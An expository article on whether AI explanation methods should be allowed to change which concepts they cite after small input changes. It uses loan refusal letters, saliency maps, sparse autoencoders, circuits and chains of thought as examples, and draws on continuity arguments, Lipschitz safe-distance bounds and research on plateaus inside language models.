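# Should small input changes be allowed to flip which concepts an explanation cites?

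## What an explanation cites and when the citation flips

An explanation method takes an AI model and one of its inputs and produces an explanation of the model's output. The model may combine millions of numbers to reach that output, but the explanation usually names only a few things, such as pixels, concepts, internal components, or reasons in words. The set of things it names is its citation. Sometimes a tiny change to the input changes the citation but not the output. This change in the citation is a flip, and researchers disagree about whether it counts against the explanation.

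Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant. The explanation method scores each factor by how much it pushed towards refusal: income 0.40, debt 0.31, credit history 0.30, and everything else far lower. The lender writes to the applicant with the top two reasons, income and debt. A clerk then corrects the opening date of an old account by a few days. The score for credit history rises to 0.32, the other scores stay the same, and the model still refuses. A letter written now would cite income and credit history.

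Lenders do send letters like this. US law requires a creditor who refuses an application to state the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The rule doesn't prescribe a single way to choose the reasons. It also lets the lender name a factor without describing how or why it hurt the application, so the applicant sees the cited factors but not the numbers behind them.

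### Scores and the citation cut from them

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) distinguish a list of scores for every factor from a set of factors without values. People often confuse the two. A method may produce the set directly or derive it from the scores by a stated rule. The most common rule, top k, keeps the k factors with the highest scores. They describe a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that works this way. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in model score among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares.

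In the loan example, the scores hardly moved, but half of the citation changed. Reporting only the top two reasons discards the margins between scores. Income led debt by 0.09 and debt led history by only 0.01, but the letter presents income and debt as equals. The flip also depends on how many reasons the lender reports. A lender who reported one reason, or three, would have sent the same letter before and after the correction.

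It is harder to establish how often real factors lie this close. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) offers a hint from simulated applicants. Scoring them against a different reference group of passing applicants changed the leading reason for 32 percent of those refused. The method changed while the inputs stayed fixed, so these are not flips in the sense used here. The change also reordered the scores considerably (the median rank correlation between the two sets was 0.67). Still, the first reason on a refusal letter can evidently depend on the choice of reference group, which the applicant never sees.

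A citation that never flips can still be a poor one. Shanklin and colleagues give a case in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the model's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either half of the pair would lower the risk score by 4, more than fixing either factor in the letter. Whether the letter is accurate depends on what "principal reason" means. Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and an explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not its citation ever flips.

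### Four kinds of explanation

The loan letter is an easy case, with few factors and a visible cut. Other explanations make their selection in less obvious places.

A saliency map explains an image classifier's output by scoring every pixel. The simplest version calculates how fast the predicted class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly (the gradient), ignores the sign, and divides by the total so that the pixel scores add up to one. Integrated gradients, a refinement, sums the gradients over a series of images running from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Neither version sets a cutoff for which pixels the explanation cites. People looking at the map choose one by eye, and researchers set one explicitly by keeping the k highest-scoring pixels. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017),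 whose image experiments introduced the deliberate search for flips, kept the top 1,000. A small change here is noise that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount, too little for a person to notice.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active units, called latents, each labelled with a concept. Given an activation vector h, it computes z = φ(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and φ sets most entries of z to zero. Two common choices of φ are ReLU, which zeroes negative entries, and TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. A latent that falls just short of the cutoff is therefore left out of the list. Readers often shorten the list further by looking only at the strongest few latents. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues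 (2025) treat the k most active latents as the cited concepts. They make a small change to the input by replacing a single token (a word or piece of a word) or adding one at the end of the text.

A circuit explanation cites parts of the model itself. A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph said to carry out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. The cited parts are usually edges, which carry values from one component to another. To score an edge, researchers run the model on a prompt, replace that edge's value with the one it would have on an altered prompt, and record how much the output changes. Doing this exactly for every edge is slow, so faster methods estimate the effect from gradients. Researchers then prune the graph using these scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023)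 again sorts the edges by score and keeps the top k, while other methods use a threshold or require the surviving edges to connect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that pruning can amplify small fluctuations in the scores into large differences between circuits.

Testing a circuit differs from testing the loan letter. The exact score of an edge belongs to a single prompt and its altered twin, but researchers normally average scores over a set of prompts before pruning. A small input change therefore means changing the set slightly, by drawing new prompts from the same source or paraphrasing the existing ones. Paraphrasing may be a bigger change than it seems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it searches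 for a circuit in each template separately.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out on the way to its answer. The concepts it cites are the reasons given in the text. The model selects them as it writes, so there is no list of scores to inspect, and identifying them takes judgement. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in medical cases and compared the written reasoning. In a hand-sorted sample of the pairs that diverged most, some shifted the blame from one factor to another, and some added or dropped a diagnostic step although the outcome was identical. A model that picks its words partly at random can also give different reasons for the same prompt. This variation is the noise floor, and a difference between two chains of thought means little until one knows how large the noise floor is.

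It is also hard to define a "small" change to text. Li and colleagues count token edits and assume that meaning shifts roughly in proportion to the count. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but inserting the word "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, instead grade changes by how much they disturb the reasoning, from 0 for a paraphrase or synonym to 3 for a change that clearly moves support from one answer to another. A large change in meaning, such as calling bacon a vegetable, can still score 0 if the argument never depended on bacon being meat. When they compared automatic measures with human grades, the distance between text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) showed almost no correlation with the grades, while a language model given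 the question and the grading guide reached a correlation of about 0.89. A small change in an embedding is therefore weak evidence that a change to the text is trivial.

### Measuring a flip

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the usual test, which is to explain an input and a slightly different version of it, then measure how similar the two explanations are. The right measure depends on the type of explanation, and two are standard for citations. Overlap is the share of the top k items that two citations have in common. The Jaccard index is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in either citation. The two loan letters each give two reasons and share one, so their overlap is 0.5 and their Jaccard index is 1/3. In one example from Li and colleagues, changing one token kept two of the original top five concepts, which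 gives an overlap of 0.4 and a Jaccard index of 0.25.

For citations of equal size, the two measures always rank pairs in the same order of closeness, though the Jaccard index is lower for any partial match. The Jaccard index is useful when sizes differ, as when a threshold admits forty edges on one run and sixty on another. Neither measure reflects the order of items within a citation or the scores behind them. The same value can also mean different things in different settings, because the overlap expected by chance is k divided by the number of candidates, which is 20 percent for two reasons out of ten and about 2 percent for 1,000 pixels out of 50,000.

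These measures compare two particular explanations, whereas continuity is a property of the explanation method over a whole range of inputs. A method is continuous if you can keep the change in its explanation as small as you like by making the change in the input small enough. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists continuity among seven properties worth checking. Other reviews in its comparison use headings such as robustness or stability, so readers should check which definition each author uses.

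A stricter demand limits how fast the explanation may change. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local version, since nobody expects the same explanation for two very different inputs. Writing f(x) for the explanation of input x, they ask whether there is a number L such that

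‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖

for every x close enough to x₀. They estimate L by searching a small region around x₀ for the input with the largest ratio. A finite L implies continuity at x₀, while the reverse fails: the square root of a number is continuous at zero, but its slope there has no limit. They also decline to name a value of L that is good enough in general, because what is reasonable depends on what the explanation is for.

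In the loan example, the scores and the citation give very different results on this test. Suppose the lender scales its data so that the corrected date amounts to a change of 0.01, and the history score rises evenly along the way. The scores moved by 0.02, a ratio of 2. The change in the citation, measured as one minus the overlap, was 0.5, a ratio of 50. For two files only 0.0001 apart, on either side of the point where history overtakes debt, the ratio for the scores is still 2, but the ratio for the citation is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the files get closer. The scores can therefore satisfy a Lipschitz bound while the citation is discontinuous, and some flips of this sort are provably unavoidable.

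Results also depend on which small change the tester tries. A random perturbation is noise chosen without regard to the explanation, such as moving each pixel up or down by a fixed amount according to a coin toss. A natural perturbation is one that occurs in ordinary use, like the clerk's correction or a synonym. For data made up of categories, which can't be changed slightly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a version of the natural test that compares each case only with nearby real cases in the test data.

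A worst-case perturbation is a small input change found by searching for the one that alters the explanation most. Ghorbani and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They maximise the difference between the explanations before and after the change, while keeping the predicted label the same and changing no pixel by more than a set amount. The overlap between the two sets of top k pixels is hard to optimise directly because it changes in steps and has no useful gradient. One of their attacks therefore reduces the combined importance of the pixels that started in the top k. Li and colleagues do something similar for text, using a smooth measure to propose candidate tokens and the actual overlap to choose among them. To test more natural changes, they also had another language model write 50 versions of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym.

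A successful worst-case search shows that a small input change can flip the citation, but not how often people would encounter such a flip. Testing random or natural changes gives an idea of the frequency but can miss a flip that a determined person would find. The clerk's correction produced a natural flip. A lender who tried thousands of harmless edits until the letter stopped citing debt would have found a worst-case flip.

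### Two opposed views

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation valid for one input should stay roughly constant for nearby inputs. On this view, a flip in the cited concepts counts against the explanation.

On the other view, the concepts worth citing are often either present or absent, so an accurate list of them must change abruptly when one replaces another. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give the example of a lender who may rightly refuse a 17-year-old applicant and accept a nearly identical 18-year-old, because only the second has the legal capacity to borrow. The example is about decisions, but it also applies to the reasons given for them.

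## Why no rule can forbid every flip

Only a method that cites the same concepts for every input can guarantee that a small change to the input never changes the citation. This can be proved for any explanation method and any model, provided the inputs can vary without gaps.

### A list that varies has to jump

A model refuses two loan applicants. The letter to one cites income and debt, and the letter to the other cites income and credit history. If every figure in a loan file can take any value within a range, there is a possible file at every point on the straight line between these two. If the model would also refuse all of those files, the letter for the file halfway along must differ from at least one of the two original letters, so at least one half of the line has different letters at its ends. The same argument applies when that half is cut in two, and so on. After 20 cuts, the remaining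 stretch is about a millionth of the original length, and the files at its ends still get different letters.

In general, a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete one is constant. A connected space, such as the line between the two files, is all in one piece. The set of possible citations is discrete because, if each citation names k items, two different citations differ in at least one item, so the change between them (measured as one minus the overlap) is at least 1/k. Continuity requires the citation to change by less than 1/k when the change in the input is small enough, which means the citation can't change at all. Every input therefore sits inside a small region where the citation stays the same. In a connected space, a chain of overlapping regions links any two inputs, so the citation is the same everywhere.

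This argument doesn't apply to scores, since a score can take any value between 0.30 and 0.31. The jump happens when the explanation keeps only the k highest-scoring concepts.

The halving argument works along any route, not just a straight one. If a lender changed the income figure first and the debt figure afterwards, the letter's citation would still flip somewhere along the way. Every route from the files with one citation to the files with another therefore crosses a boundary where the citation flips. The exception is a model whose refused files fall into two separate groups with accepted files in between. The lender could then cite one pair of reasons throughout the first group and another throughout the second, and the citation would never change without the decision changing too.

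The argument doesn't require any flip to be large. A series of flips that each replace one item can connect two citations with no items in common. So a rule could still limit how many items change at once, even though no rule can forbid every change.

Text is different because tokens are discrete. The only change smaller than a one-token edit is no change at all, so a continuity requirement rules out almost nothing. A method could satisfy it even if every one-token edit changed which concepts it cites. A weaker version of the argument still holds. If two prompts have different citations and someone edits one into the other a token at a time, at least one of those edits must flip the citation, though that edit may or may not change the meaning much.

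An explanation that cites the same concepts for every applicant would be useless to someone who was refused, yet it would score well on stability. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small, ordinary disturbances such as measurement noise. A method that gives everyone the same explanation has a Δ of zero and scores a perfect 1. This is a good reason to use the index as it is intended, alongside checks of faithfulness rather than in place of them.

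Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, describes a similar conflict for physical machines. The title refers to an old puzzle about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and a donkey that starts at either bale stays there. If the donkey's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started, then at every later time some starting points leave it between the bales. Lamport concludes that no physical mechanism can turn a continuously varying input into a discrete choice within a bounded time. The mechanism must either allow outcomes in between or have no limit on how long it takes to decide.

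Explanation software produces a discrete list on time, so it gives up continuity. It can produce the list on time because its circuits work on voltages that already fall into two separate ranges, as Lamport notes of digital computers in general. The difficulty arises only when a computer must digitise a continuous signal or respond to a device running on its own clock.

People who hear of the principle usually look for a way around it, and Lamport rejects two that could also be tried with explanations. One is to add a third option. A driver at a railway crossing who can't tell whether there is time to cross could stop, but then has to decide whether the case is too close to call. A lender might print "debt and credit history, tied" whenever the two scores are within 0.01. The letter would still flip where the gap passes 0.01, though the flip is milder because the tied letter contains both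 competing reasons.

The other way to try to avoid flips is to add randomness. Lamport replies that random vibrations are as likely to keep a ball balanced on a knife edge as to tip it off. A lender could draw lots between nearly tied reasons, with odds that shift gradually as the scores change. This would replace the sharp flip with a continuous change in the probability of each letter, but each applicant would still receive one letter or the other, and the added noise means the same file submitted twice could produce both.

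### A safe distance from the next flip

A ban on all flips is out of reach, but a guarantee against flips within a known distance is not. Suppose each score has Lipschitz constant L, so that changing the input by a distance r changes no score by more than Lr. Let g be the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one down. At worst, a cited item loses Lr while an uncited item gains Lr, which narrows the gap by 2Lr. The top k can't change while 2Lr is smaller than g, which means that they are safe from every change smaller than

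g / (2L).

In the loan example, the debt score was 0.01 higher than the credit history score, so g = 0.01. With L = 1, the safe distance would be 0.005. But the clerk's correction moved the history score twice as far as it moved the data, so L is at least 2 and the formula guarantees no more than 0.0025. The letter flipped at 0.005, where the history score reached 0.31. The guaranteed distance is smaller because the formula allows for debt falling while history rises, and here the debt score did not change.

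A sharper version replaces 2L with the fastest rate at which the difference between the two scores can change. That rate is 2 in the loan example, which gives 0.005, the true flipping point. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, derive a ratio of this kind for saliency maps, dividing the gap between two features' scores by the size of the difference between their gradients. When they tried to train models to make this ratio large, training hardly converged, so they worked with the gap and the gradients separately.

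Reporting smaller scores does not increase the safe distance, because halving every score halves both g and L. Chen and colleagues point out that making the scores change more slowly is not sufficient either, because two scores that barely move can still swap places if they start close enough together. They illustrate this with two altered saliency maps of one image. The map closer to the original by ordinary distance kept only 36 percent of the original top 50 pixels, while the more distant map kept 92 percent.

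The safe distance differs from input to input and shrinks to zero at a tie. By the halving argument, some inputs are arbitrarily close to a flip, so no lender can promise every applicant the same positive distance. The safe distance also differs between the items in one citation. Income led history by 0.10, so with L = 2 income was guaranteed to keep its place for any change below 0.025, ten times the distance guaranteed for debt. In its letter, the lender could truthfully describe income as a secure reason and debt as a marginal one.

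An auditor can enforce this. If a method's developer states a value for L, a change of size r may flip the citation only where the gap was 2Lr or less. For the clerk's correction, with r = 0.01 and L = 2, that limit is 0.04, and the actual gap was 0.01, so the flip is allowed. A flip from a gap of 0.2 would show that the scores had jumped too, and that the stated L was wrong. The test depends on an accurate L, which is hard to calculate for a large network, and for some methods no finite value exists. In a ReLU network, for instance, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so a plain gradient map has no Lipschitz bound across those points.

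Some published "stability" guarantees don't concern flips. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) also derives a safe radius from a Lipschitz constant and a gap, but the gap is between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. The radius limits how many features one can hide or reveal, with the citation held fixed, before the prediction might change. A large radius of this kind is no evidence that the citation would stay the same if the input changed.

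### Sparse learning and its instability

The case against banning flips sometimes draws on a theorem about how models learn. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that sparsity and stability, two popular aims in machine learning, conflict. A sparse algorithm builds a model that uses few of the available features. The standard example is Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so sets many weights to exactly zero. An algorithm is stable if removing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's errors. Its uniform stability bound is a number β such that removing any single example from any training set changes the loss on any test case by at most β, and in a stable algorithm β shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

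For Lasso the theorem runs as follows. Let Z be a class of training sets with m features, and let a larger class contain the same sets with every feature duplicated. Then on the larger class

β ≥ max ℓ(S, z),

where ℓ(S, z) is the loss of a Lasso model trained on a set S from Z when it meets a test case z whose correct label is zero, and the maximum runs over all S and z. The right-hand side is the worst error the algorithm can make on such a case, and it does not shrink as data accumulates. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and rarely sets any to zero, has a bound that falls in proportion to one over the number of examples.

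The proof starts with the training set and test case that produce the worst error, and duplicates every feature. Lasso can then put its weights on the first copies or the second copies with the same objective value. Next, the proof adds a training example with label zero, in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies hold the test case's values. A model that uses only the first copies correctly predicts zero for this example, so it is optimal. If the example is removed, a model that uses only the second copies is also optimal, but it makes the worst possible error on the removed example, so one deletion can change the loss from zero to its maximum.

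Xu and colleagues conclude that "a sparse algorithm cannot be stable and vice versa", but their theorem does not prove that short explanations must be unstable. It concerns the removal of a training example, whereas a flip follows a change to the input of a trained model. It also defines stability by prediction errors, not by which features the model selects. Switching between two identical features can leave every ordinary prediction unchanged, and the proof needs an artificial example in which the copies differ.

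A sparse autoencoder with ReLU is a counterexample to the broader reading. Its weights are fixed after training, so no latent's activation can change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the model's internal activations (a Lipschitz bound). Most latents are zero, so the values are also sparse, and only the list of active latents has to jump. With TopK, the values jump too, because a latent that drops out of the top k goes straight from a positive value to zero.

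The theorem applies more directly when the explanation method is a learning algorithm. LIME, for example, explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model to the AI model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. These copies are the training examples, so if the fit uses Lasso, removing one could switch the cited feature to a near-duplicate. But this variation would come from the choice of copies, so it belongs to the noise floor.

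Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies more on the first, a stable ranking is the same for every model the training process might produce, and a complete ranking has no ties. The proof takes four lines, and they also checked it by computer. Training with different random seeds produces some models that rely more on the first of two correlated features and some that rely more on the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking is unfaithful to some models.

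Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times on the same data, each measure can come out as the main driver about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. But these switches occur between different models, so each ranking may be accurate about its own model. A lender who has deployed one model can have a complete and faithful ranking for it, but can't present that ranking as a fact about credit risk that another round of training would confirm. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting a tie where the average shows no clear leader.

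### When even the scores must jump

So far, the scores could always vary smoothly even when the list of cited concepts changed abruptly. The scores cannot always do so when an explanation advises people how to change a decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies attributions, which give each feature a positive or negative weight. A person can read the weights as advice about which features to raise and which to lower. Recourse is the ability to act on such advice and get a better result.

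Write x for a person's current features and u(x, y) for the person's gain from moving to new features y. The person can move at most a distance δ, possibly under further constraints (nobody can lower their age), and needs a gain of at least τ. Let T(x) be the set of all y that the person can reach and that bring a gain of τ or more. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

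φ(x) = α(y − x) for some y in T(x) and some α > 0.

The arrow must point towards at least one place worth reaching, but it can have any length. Where T(x) is empty, no advice could help, so any attribution is acceptable. This requirement is lenient, and a method that doesn't also have to be continuous can always meet it, for instance by pointing to the nearest sufficient change.

The theorem is that for any δ above zero and any τ, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It rests on three mild conditions:

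- The gain depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- There are two outputs such that going from one to the other brings a sufficient gain, while staying at the first does not.
- The input space contains a straight segment longer than δ along which the person may move freely.

The result covers people who can change anything, people who can change at most a fixed number of features, and people who can move only in certain directions.

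One feature and the model f(x) = x² are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2. From x = 0.75, moving left to −1.25 raises the output by exactly 1, since 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1. Anyone further right can't succeed by moving left. By symmetry, anyone below −0.75 can't succeed by moving right. Between −0.75 and 0.75, both directions work. To point people in a direction that works, the attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction to someone who could have succeeded by going either way.

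How much damage this does depends on the method. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, gives the attribution 2x for this model, which is continuous and points in a workable direction everywhere except at x = 0. Integrated gradients does much worse in another of Fokkema and colleagues' examples, where the person wants to lower the output of f(x) = exp(−x²). With the reference input at zero, its attribution is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. It therefore points left for everyone to the right of δ, though within their reach only a move to the right would lower the output.

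They also built a small image example, inspired by one author's failed attempts to upload a photo for a Dutch railway card. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the photo if the result is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the applicant could fix the photo by making the background either lighter or darker. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a weight of zero. The versions of LIME and SHAP (another widely used attribution method) that they tried produced flat maps that were no more helpful.

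With two features, the advice can jump even though it never has to reverse along a line. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else, and each refused person is advised to take the shortest way out. Someone slightly right of the centre should go right, and someone slightly left of it should go left. At the centre, every direction is equally good, and no choice of direction there makes the advice continuous.

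The circle is a counterexample to the shortest-way-out rule, and whether any other rule could avoid flips there depends on how far people can move. If everyone can move a distance of 2, the advice "go right" gets every refused person out and never changes, but someone near the left edge would have to cross almost the whole circle when the exit was right beside them.

Fokkema and colleagues prove only that some models are problematic. A set of accepted inputs is convex if the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. When the set is convex, the nearest accepted input is always unique and moves continuously with x, so advice to move there is both continuous and recourse sensitive. A linear credit model meets this condition. Convexity is no longer guaranteed once the model includes even a squared term, and they expect problems with most decision trees and neural networks.

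The paper also describes exactly which models cause the conflict when people can change only one feature at a time. Continuous advice is possible only if the people who have options can be sorted into groups by the change they should make, with no two groups touching. If people who can succeed only by raising their income border people who can succeed only by cutting their debt, the advice has to jump from one feature to the other. Of the cases the theorem covers, this is the most similar to the flips in a loan letter.

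The theorem also applies only to explanations that give advice. A letter listing the factors that lowered an applicant's score is not a guarantee of what would raise it, and neither, usually, is a saliency map or a circuit. The theorem does not settle whether the scores in such explanations can be continuous. The constant-map argument still applies to any list drawn from those scores.

A discontinuity can affect many people even if no one stands exactly on it. In the circle, the shortest-way-out rule is discontinuous only at the centre, and the chance that someone stands exactly there is zero. But Fokkema and colleagues argue that every user in the neighbourhood of such a point can find a similar person who received very different advice. In extreme cases, every user is close to a discontinuity. How many people are affected depends on the shape of the discontinuity and on how similar two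 people must be to count as neighbours. If refused people are spread evenly over the circle, 1 percent of them are within 0.1 of the centre. If the jump ran along a full diameter, like the boundary between two citations, about 13 percent would be within 0.1 of it.

Fokkema and colleagues still rank recourse above continuity where the two conflict, because the advice is meant to help people change the outcome. They would allow jumps only in the cases that require them, and suggest offering several workable directions at once as one way to make jumps rarer.

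## The case for allowing flips: concepts that are themselves discrete

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant the day before her eighteenth birthday because she is too young to sign a loan agreement. Two days later she applies again with the same file, and the model refuses her because her income is too low. Her age has barely changed and the decision is the same, but the first refusal letter should cite her age and the second should cite her income. This is a warranted flip, meaning one that reflects a real change in the model's computation. Citing her age again in the second letter would be a missed change, an error in which the explanation stays the same although the computation has changed.

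The general argument runs as follows:

1. Some concepts either apply to an input or do not, with nothing in between.
2. Models compute with some of these concepts, so their computation changes abruptly where such a concept starts or stops applying.
3. A faithful explanation names the concepts the model computed with.
4. Therefore a faithful explanation must sometimes change abruptly after a small change to the input.

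Negation is the clearest example. If an explanation cites "rent paid" for both "the tenant has paid the rent" and "the tenant has not paid the rent", it is false for one of them.

The claim about faithful explanations follows more or less from the definition of faithfulness, but the claim about how models compute needs evidence. The law draws a line at 18, but a model trained on ages and repayments might have learned a gradual change with age instead. Most neural networks consist of continuous operations, so their internal values can't jump as a numerical input varies. The closest they can get to a sharp boundary is a large change over a short distance, with little change on either side.

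### Plateaus inside language models

The best evidence for steep boundaries comes from experiments on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They recorded the vector at that word after the first layer, replaced it in turn with 50 blends ranging from one prompt's vector to the other's, and measured how far the model's final activations moved.

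In one pair, a sentence about a house at the end of the street ended with either "was very" or "was in". The output hardly moved at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. When the last words were near-synonyms, such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and grew steeper with training. The output of untrained models changed almost linearly, so models must learn the boundaries during training.

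*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the jumps to GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Freezing the output of these blocks made the plateaus vanish, while freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. The MLP blocks were also most sensitive to their input at the point where the output jumped, and more of their units switched on or off there. At least in this model, the jump in the output coincides with a change in the computation.

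A steep boundary does not necessarily separate two concepts, though. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether such boundaries are tied to concepts in six models. They found a direction for each concept by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. They then rotated unrelated activations towards that direction until the downstream response passed a threshold, and did the same for mixtures of two concepts. If a model responds only to the size of a change, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions should cross the threshold at the same angle as either one alone. If each concept triggers the response independently, the mixture has to be rotated about 41 percent further.

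Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the result by an exponent p, which is 2 if only size matters and infinite if concepts are independent switches. The median for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30, against 2.02 for random directions. At an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5 percent further than it would if only size mattered. Their estimates of the concept directions are imperfect, which pulls the exponent towards 2. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, or 12 to 15 percent further. Concept directions do seem to be special to these models, but they are far from behaving like independent switches. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that plateaus may reflect a general robustness to disturbance that has little to do with individual concepts.

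### Symbolic interactions

A bolder claim is that networks reason with a short list of logical rules. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, chose ten parts of an input, such as phrases or image patches, and ran the model on all 1,024 combinations of masked and visible parts. They fitted a sum of AND and OR terms to the outputs. For example, an AND term for "not" and "paid" adds its weight to the score only when both words are visible, while an OR term adds its weight when at least one of them is.

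Of about 2,000 possible terms, only 10 to 79 on average had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on the masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Many terms recurred across inputs. In photographs of people with glasses, a dictionary of 100 common terms covered 83 percent of the noticeable ones.

These results are good for anyone who wants short explanations, but they don't establish that the concepts are discrete. The terms switch on and off because the masks either show or hide each phrase, so no term could apply halfway. Brightening a photograph slightly leaves every patch visible, so every term still applies and only the weights can change. The experiment doesn't test whether those weights change smoothly or jump. The list of noticeable terms could still flip if a weight fell below the cutoff, but the cutoff would be the cause.

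The fitting procedure also favours small total weights, which encourages a short list but doesn't guarantee one. Ren, Gao and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), that only a few terms matter if three conditions hold. Two of these conditions concern how the model behaves when parts of the input are hidden. Zhang and colleagues describe their terms as a projection of the model's reasoning, not fully equivalent to the function it computes.

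### Concepts on circles and curves

Some concepts inside language models look continuous. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the seven weekdays form a circle in calendar order. The days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, but "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggests the circle might represent time itself, with the weekday names as points along it.

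Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offer the strongest evidence for the continuous view. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the activation along the curve, probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They found the same pattern for months, letters and people's ages. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's output distributions, with correlations of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for days, letters and ages.

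In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reply that the smoothness depends on which layer one intervenes on. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the circle at layer 2 instead, the later layers hardly responded near each weekday but responded strongly in between, so the output changed in seven steps.

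They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days:

- **Time of day** shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
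- **Uncertainty between two days** pulled the activation inwards, towards the centre of the circle, but left it in line with one of the two days.
- **Ordinary web text** seemed to fill the gaps at first. Most of that spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the typical spread within a day was 0.23 of the circle's radius, against 0.90 between neighbouring days.

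For weekdays, the evidence favours the discrete reading, and a citation that switches from Monday to Tuesday can be accurate. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Part of the step pattern also comes from the weekday names in the model's vocabulary, since the pattern shrank but did not disappear when the researchers excluded those words from the output.

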